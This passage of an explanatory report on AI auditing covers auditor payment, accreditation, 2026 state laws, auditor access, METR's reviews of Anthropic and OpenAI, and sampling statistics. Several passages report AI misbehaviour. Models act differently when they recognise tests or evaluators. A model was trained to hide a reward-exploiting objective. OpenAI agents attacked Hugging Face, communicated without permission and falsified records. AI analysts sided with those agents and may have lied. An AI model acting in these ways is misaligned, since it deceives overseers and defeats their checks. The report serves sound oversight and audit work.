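Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives for AI but recommend none yet because the evidence is limited. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they would lose money by misjudging a risk. But they would mostly care about losses they cover. An insurer might pay to learn whether the bank's assistant leaks account details, but take little interest in poor advice that never leads to a claim.

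A regulator could run a central fund, as in Gujarat. This would require a law, staff and money, and honest audits cost more than bad ones; the Gujarat fund paid almost twice the going rate. Even running a list of auditors can be expensive. California's Government Operations Agency expected a 2025 version of its scheme for enrolling auditors to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

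An industry levy would spread the cost, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for many more audits. If an industry body spent the money, though, the companies might still influence the choice of auditor. Business customers could also pay. Banks that use the same model, for example, could share the cost of auditing its developer, although each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay. Philanthropists already fund much of the work on frontier AI, but auditors may then depend on a few donors instead of a few clients.

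Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Accord's signatories are due to have hired external auditors by the same date, and the Accord does not prohibit them from choosing and paying the auditors themselves.

The bank could adopt parts of the Gujarat design without waiting for a new system. A board committee, rather than the executives who run the assistant, could choose the auditor. The committee could fix the fee and a three-year term in advance, agree to tell the regulator if it dismisses the auditor early, and pay a second firm to repeat a random tenth of the auditor's tests. The bank would still pay the auditor, but its managers would have less power to punish the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

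### Competence and accreditation

An independent auditor can still lack the skills to find problems. Technical evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how models behave and how attackers exploit them, but may have less experience judging whether a company's controls worked all year or whether it handed over complete records. Accountants do that work routinely but may not know how to get a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Certification bodies can judge how an organisation manages AI against a published standard without having to test a model in depth. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

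The usual remedy for gaps in an auditor's expertise is a mixed team. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit and letting that auditor bring in specialists, for example on biological weapons. The lead auditor could become a figurehead for a subcontractor who does the real work. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

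Accreditation gives buyers some evidence of a certifier's competence. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines the certifier's procedures and staff and observes some of its audits. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from selling consultancy on such systems.

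If the bank gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, customers have reason to believe that competent people examined how the bank manages AI. They still don't know how often the assistant reveals a balance before checking the customer's identity. Accreditation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the bank chose and paid the certifier.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a watchdog modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. The watchdog could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

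### Attempts to create a profession

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. AVERI promotes external audits of frontier AI and works on standards for them, but does not conduct audits itself (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. Its funders include current and former employees of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer that would probably benefit if audits became common.

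Three state laws passed in 2026 also deal with who may audit AI. Their final texts and dates are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

| Law | Became law | What it does | Main dates |
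|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026, with the governor's signature | Lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; application rules and criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for them | Register due by 1 January 2029; unregistered auditors may not do covered audits from that date |
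| Virginia HB 797 | 8 April 2026, with the governor's approval | Orders a study of a framework for verification organisations | Took effect on 1 July 2026; study due by 1 November 2026 |

SB 813 does not require companies to hire a designated organisation. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The state agency must consider whether applicants for designation have enough technical expertise and are free from the assessed company's control. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited is relevant but does not settle the case.

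Auditors must follow AB 1405 only when they audit controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that a company commissions solely to keep its promise under the Accord would presumably fall outside it. Registered auditors may not audit anything they materially designed or operated, or accept an audit if financial or other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

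The act is weaker on the other parts of independence. Auditors must give their report to the company but need not publish it, and the act does not protect them from dismissal over an unfavorable finding. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they work on the audit.

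Virginia has gone less far. Its bill originally created a state licence for verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but legislators replaced this with a study of whether licensing is feasible. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended.

A small group of people is building the profession. Fathom, a group that promotes verification organisations, was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom also helps to fund AVERI. Staff of Fathom, AIUC, METR and Apollo Research helped write the AAL paper. This overlap is understandable in a new field, but some of the people proposing rules for auditors could gain from the demand those rules create.

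### Who will do the audits?

The Accord asks companies to hire independent auditors but does not define them, and critics make a similar complaint about the Illinois law that requires yearly audits of frontier developers. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The supply of auditors is certainly small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Kahn adds that people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

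Some critics have a commercial interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it might win business if companies had to use accredited assessors. Her argument still seems right, and people who do not sell audits have similar worries. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

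Brundage proposes addressing the shortage with what he calls "dream teams". One team might combine staff from an audit firm, a computer security testing company, an AI safety non-profit and a university. He and his colleagues believe that auditors who draw on such people could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels. They also acknowledge that requiring more audits could encourage auditors to produce many poor ones.

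People also disagree over whether standards or registration should come first. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called a register "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, who testified in favour at the same hearing, called the bill "a good first step". The final act requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

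Waiting for the auditing profession to mature would leave companies checking themselves for years, so it seems reasonable to start with mixed teams and narrow audits, although weak early audits could set the norm. The Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors a year before California must publish its criteria and two years before the state must open its register. Until then, boards will mostly have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent and independent.

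## Giving the auditor access and gathering evidence

Even an independent and competent auditor needs evidence, and the company under audit holds most of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of frontier models can also strongly influence the timing and scope of any assessment that uses non-public information. In the earlier example of the bank, the developer of the model behind the bank's assistant holds some of the evidence but has no agreement with the bank's auditor.

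### Testing through an interface

An auditor with the same access as any customer can open an account, ask the bank's assistant for a balance and see whether it requires a one-time code. This doesn't expose company secrets or other people's data, and the bank cannot prepare for tests it doesn't know about. The auditor will find failures that are easy to trigger, but the tests won't show how often real customers meet them, or whether they come from the model, the bank's instructions or the software that checks the code. Testing without permission may also expose the auditor to legal claims. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create "safe harbors" for good-faith testers who follow established practice.

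The model may also treat a tester differently from a customer. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to staff of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to spot. The bank's auditor should at least use accounts that look ordinary.

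A company can also let the auditor test a version without some of its safeguards. Suppose a bank's model alone would reveal a customer's balance in 40 of 100 attempts, and a separate filter catches 39 of them. An auditor who tests only the finished product would see one failure and would not know that the bank is relying almost entirely on the filter. The auditor needs both versions, because tests without the filter show what an attacker who got past it could obtain, but not what customers experience. Limiting who can use the less protected version, and for how long, reduces the risk that someone will steal the auditor's login and misuse it.

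Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the developer may show outsiders only a summary of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that METR could read the raw reasoning and that no special tool or setting unlocked abilities METR did not know about.

### Logs of real use

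Stored conversations show what the assistant did with real customers. An auditor could search the bank's August logs for conversations in which someone asked for account details and check, usually in a sample, whether the code came first. But if the bank keeps the text of each conversation and not the assistant's lookups in the account records, the auditor may be unable to tell whose balance the assistant gave out.

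Logs also can't show a failure that nobody has triggered yet. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, gives more weight to evidence from real use, because a model may behave well whenever it detects a test. Both points seem right, so an auditor who can get logs should still run tests.

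Logs pose a greater risk to users' privacy than any other kind of access. The bank's logs contain addresses, debts and complaints that customers did not intend for an auditor to read. The bank can replace names and account numbers with codes, as long as the same customer always gets the same code. It can also keep the logs on its own computers, give access only to named members of the audit team, and record which conversations they open.

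### Weights, internal activity and training data

An auditor with a model's weights can train it a little more, which is called fine-tuning, to see whether this easily brings out an ability the model does not display. As the model processes a text, it uses its weights to compute further numbers, called its internal activity. An auditor who can read this activity can look for patterns that appear when, for example, the model recognises a test. Neither method would reveal that the bank forgot to update its fee table, and researchers can interpret only part of what goes on inside a large model.

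Weights are also the most dangerous thing to lose, but the auditor does not have to take a copy. It can work on the developer's machines, or write an analysis for the developer to run and receive only the results. If the bank rents the model through an interface, it cannot provide either kind of access, so its auditor would have to ask the developer.

Auditors can use training data to explain behaviour that tests only detect. An auditor of a hiring tool might find that it was trained on ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men. With a chatbot, the auditor might find the test questions in the training data, so a high score would mean little. But nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data alone, and there is far too much data for people to read, so auditors have to search it. The data may contain personal information and copyrighted material, and competitors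 could learn a lot from how the developer selected it.

### Documents and interviews

Policies, test results, incident reports and records of changes show what a company meant to do and what it knew. They do not prove that staff followed the policies, but comparing them carefully can reveal a good deal. In its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited a survey in which none of 16 staff believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR checked this claim against another Anthropic document for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Five of the 16 had originally answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

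Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents and an auditor with none both "can't get anything done", and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer can tell the auditor which of two conflicting policies the team really follows, or that a test in the records never ran properly. But people forget, may fear for their jobs, and may let slip secrets unrelated to the audit. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without their managers.

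In 2025, METR asked to speak to Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers to its questions, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the written answers, but one interview is weak evidence.

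### Why querying a model may not be enough

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they sent queries and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access, which adds the model's weights and internal activity, and for what they called outside-the-box access, which covers the code, data, documents and internal test results.

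They argue that there are so many possible questions that a tester can easily miss the few that cause a failure. An auditor with the weights can find these failures faster by calculating which changes to a question make a harmful answer more likely. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that earlier training had only suppressed. Querying a model also does little to explain a failure, since the model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The auditor can use documents and internal test results to decide where to look.

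Deeper access could leak valuable or dangerous information, so Casper and colleagues suggested that companies could offer it remotely or in secure rooms, backed by legal duties of confidentiality. They also asked auditors to state what access they had, because an audit that finds no problems using queries alone deserves less confidence. Their paper drew on existing research and did not compare competing audits of the same model.

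Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. First they trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. The model also began exploiting errors that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

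Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to elicit behavior that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from four teams auditing one model, and the teams differed in more than their access. METR did not consider it strong evidence that auditors could catch a seriously misaligned model. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR was not surprised that auditors caught them, especially with access to the training data. It wanted to know whether auditors would catch rarer or more sophisticated problems.

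*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, suggests that deeper access helps only auditors who can make good use of it. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools for examining the inside of a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model. Hidden behaviour was easier to find in models that had learned it from invented documents, as in the 2025 experiment, than in models that had learned it from examples.

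How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. The bank's claim about one-time codes is about the assistant's behavior, so an auditor could settle it with logs and queries. Checking a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objectives would require much more access.

### Is it the model that customers use?

A company could give the auditor one model and its customers another, deliberately or by accident. A matching name is little evidence that the models are the same, because a developer may update a model without changing its name. The company may also send some customers to a cheaper model at busy times, or test new instructions on one customer in ten.

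The auditor can begin by using digital fingerprints to check that customers are getting the system it tested. A standard calculation, called a hash, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Almost any change to the file produces a different string. The auditor records the fingerprints of the model, instructions and settings it tested, and compares them with the fingerprints of the files on the servers customers use. A match is convincing only if the auditor watches the calculation or can trust the equipment that performs it. Otherwise the company could send the fingerprint of one file while running another.

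The bank's auditor can fingerprint the instructions but not the developer's model. The auditor could ask the developer to confirm the exact model version in writing, then put the same questions to the test version and, from ordinary customer accounts, to the public one. The answers will not match word for word, because a model's wording is partly random, so the auditor has to compare how often each version gives a particular kind of answer.

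Suppose each version faces 1,000 attempts to get a balance without a code. The test version refuses 985 times and the public version 980 times. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.6 points (the standard error), so there is no reason for concern. If the public version refused only 940 times, the gap would be 4.5 points, more than five times the standard error, and the auditor should ask what differs. Even if the rates are similar, the two versions could still differ on questions the auditor did not ask.

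The auditor can also read the bank's release records to see whether anyone changed the model, instructions or tools during the audit period, and repeat the comparison on a few unannounced dates. Anyone repeating the audit later will need the same details. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact questions and the scoring rules, and that assessors often struggle to get all of these.

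### Three engagements by METR

METR has published three unusually detailed accounts of its work inside AI companies. Two cover Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. The third, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

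| | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Material | Unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample test data, written answers, one interview | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | 1.2 million entries from a message board, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers |
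| Time | About ten weeks | About three weeks | Six days on site, between 29 July and 16 August |
| Company's control over publication | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing | Right to redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point | Right to redact any non-public information; OpenAI removed some details |
| Conclusion | Risk is very low | Risk is "very low but not negligible" | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |
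| Main limits | METR could not directly verify estimates of computing power | The model may have recognised tests; weak evidence on the limits of its abilities | METR could not query the main model and relied on AI to read the records |

### What the reviews of Anthropic achieved

The 2025 review improved the report it was examining. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, the final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR had asked, for example, whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, and it did not notice a problem with this answer until METR asked for details. It then looked again, found that the answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

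METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions without finding Anthropic's evidence sufficient. In March 2026 METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a May review of another risk report, on the danger that models could automate research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

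Access did not increase steadily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* that the team's six members use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

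The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They also wrote METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

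*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what outsiders can miss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a fuller version, which METR read in confidence, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but sounded more certain than the private report.

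The November assessment involved the deepest access, but its conclusions are also the hardest for outsiders to check, so readers have to trust METR's judgment far more than readers of the 2025 review did. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, since METR could still publish its main judgments and say when they rested on redacted material.

### Limits of the investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR first planned two days on site for a team of three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to identify which agent had written each. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace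 only three of those to its transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to study a fuller set.

METR repeated the test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. This time it traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and six more to an agent, and it concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. A company that picks the evidence can leave out important parts without meaning to, so the bank's auditor could run a similar test by taking 100 customer complaints about the assistant and checking whether the matching conversations appear in the logs the bank supplied.

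The records were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found several errors in their work and found that they often sided with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied. A second reading by an unrelated model would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have hesitated to let a competitor's system process its records.

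METR could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. Some transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified, and METR could not be certain that it had found them all.

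The agreed scope left out much of what a customer or regulator would want to know. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. It also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report is a valuable account of what the agents did over about a week in July, but it is not an assessment of OpenAI's response.

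### Agreeing on what stays secret

Companies and auditors can protect secrets without withholding them from the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors a summary, though they would need a way to check it. The board can receive the full report and outsiders a shorter version.

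Redaction is harder to agree on because the company has an interest in the result. Amodei has said that Anthropic may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' findings, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Critics doubt that the company will keep to this limit. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". She also calls embedding auditors among staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors may come to see the people they examine as friends.

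A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. OpenAI commented on the draft of the Hugging Face report, and METR edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that some of its judgment calls were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and other auditors who depend on a company's goodwill probably feel the same pressure.

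It helps if the auditor can comment publicly on the redactions. In its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR considered what Anthropic had cut from its own reports, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. METR accepted all five cuts in the March report, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage and had not fully described its reason for cutting another.

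The bank could write similar terms into its contract before the audit begins. The auditor would choose which logs to read and which staff to interview, and the bank would have to answer requests within, say, five working days. The bank could remove customers' details and anything that would help a fraudster, but it could not change the conclusions, and the auditor could say publicly that the bank had removed something and whether the removal mattered. The auditor would delete its copies of customer data by a fixed date. It would list in its report every request the bank refused, so that the directors could ask why.

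## Testing a sample of what the system does

Once the bank's auditor has the logs, it must decide how many conversations to read. The bank claims that its assistant disclosed account details too early in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the August conversations in which someone asked for them. A small sample with no failures supports that claim much less than most people expect.

### A sample with no failures

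If the assistant fails in a share p of cases, a random case is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an auditor has about a 90% chance of finding no failures in 100 random conversations, and just under a 5% chance of finding none in 2,995. So an auditor who finds no failures in 2,995 random conversations can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence.

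After n clean cases, the highest plausible rate (the 95% upper bound) is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

An auditor who ran 400 test conversations and found no failures could only conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.75%, which is more than seven times the bank's limit. Failures increase the number of cases needed to show that the rate is below 0.1%, to about 4,740 if one case fails and about 6,300 if two do. The auditor should fix the sample size before starting, because adding cases after each failure until the result looks good raises the chance of a wrong pass above 5%.

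These figures assume an unlimited supply of independent cases, but the bank's claim covers only 4,000 conversations. Four failures among them would make the claim false, and a random sample of 2,108 would miss all four less than 5% of the time. The auditor could therefore confirm the claim about August if it found no failures in that sample. It would need the full 2,995 to conclude that the assistant's underlying failure rate, which is what matters for September, is below 0.1%.

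### Rare failures and targeted tests

Random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that rare but severe failures can matter a great deal once a model is in wide use. Measuring such a rate takes even more cases than ruling it out. The number needed is roughly the rate divided by the square of the standard error the auditor will accept. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes 10 million runs.

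Logs contain only what people have already tried, so the auditor also needs to write some tests aimed at the worst failures, using inputs such as expired codes or phrases that fraudsters share. It should report the results separately from the failure rate, which these tests cannot measure.

When the auditor wants an overall error rate, it can sample more heavily where it expects more mistakes and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants have almost no credit history. The auditor checks the credit model's decisions on 500 of these applicants and 500 others, and finds 20 mistakes in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw error rate is 2.2%, which is far too high because half the sample comes from 5% of the applicants. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.4%, or about 0.6%.

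In general, the auditor multiplies each failure by the probability of drawing that case in ordinary use, divided by the probability of drawing it in the audit sample, and then averages over all the sampled cases. Kim and colleagues tried this on three fairly small models, using school maths problems whose names and numbers they could vary. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem, a model made about 82% of its mistakes when a particular fraction was 2/7. By drawing more of the cases that tended to fail, the researchers matched the precision of ordinary sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs, though in one setting the reduction was less than fourfold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates of harmful answers with ten times fewer samples. Real customers' conversations are messier than maths problems, so we would not count on reductions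 at the top of this range.

Reweighting can also go badly wrong if the auditor hardly ever draws a kind of case that does fail in ordinary use, because a single failure of that kind then gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then become very unstable or even collapse. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing some ordinary cases into the targeted sample, and an auditor should do the same.

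### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Someone has to decide whether each sampled conversation is a failure, and both people and AI models get some of these decisions wrong. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases it passes. The observed failure rate combines the real failures that the grader catches with the clean cases that it wrongly flags:

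> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI grader flags 3% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The true failure rate is then 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 253 would be real failures. The grader would flag about 203 of them and wrongly flag about 97 clean conversations, for a total of 300.

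Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI graders, whose raw scores people often report as if they were exact. To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set, which the AI also grades. The margin of error has to reflect the size of both the calibration set and the main sample. In one of their examples, the grader recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers correct. An evaluator would need about 200 human-labelled cases to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test cases.

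An interval that wide cannot test the bank's claim. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 would flag 1% of conversations, ten times the bank's limit, even if the assistant never failed. A small error in the estimated specificity would therefore make the estimated failure rate unreliable, and such errors are hard to avoid. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar. With so few pairs, its real rate of false matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

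For rare failures, the auditor would do better to use an AI grader as a filter. People would read every conversation it flags, along with a random sample of those it passes, to see what it misses.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies small errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a problem with using one calibration set for two models. AI graders judged one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than the other's, and a correction based on shared calibration favoured the wrong model with high confidence. If the developer replaces the model behind the bank's assistant, the auditor should recalibrate the grader.

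### Comparing groups

An auditor of a hiring tool may need to compare how it treats different groups. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The ratio is practical for systems in use because the auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Because the ratio leaves out that information, equal ratios do not prove that a tool is fair, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) cautions.

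The same 0.75 can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many people applied:

| Applicants in each group | Selected | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 women, 16 men | 0.41 to 1.38 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 120 women, 160 men | 0.62 to 0.91 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 300 women, 400 men | 0.66 to 0.85 | 4.7 |

Here z is the difference between the two selection rates divided by its standard error. Auditors usually treat a z of 1.96 or more as statistically significant. With 40 applicants in each group, the auditor can't rule out that the tool favours women. With 1,000 in each group, the auditor can be confident that the tool selects men more often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

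Under the US guidelines behind the threshold, as reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a low ratio may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant, and regulators may then look at a longer period. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Small numbers are a particular problem under New York City's bias-audit law because the law, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

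Pooling data across positions gives larger samples but can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million applications that one company's algorithms had screened for 156 employers. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 10.6%. About 60% of the records did not give the applicant's race, so the true figures could differ if people who left it out fared better or worse than the rest.

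### When a large sample still misleads

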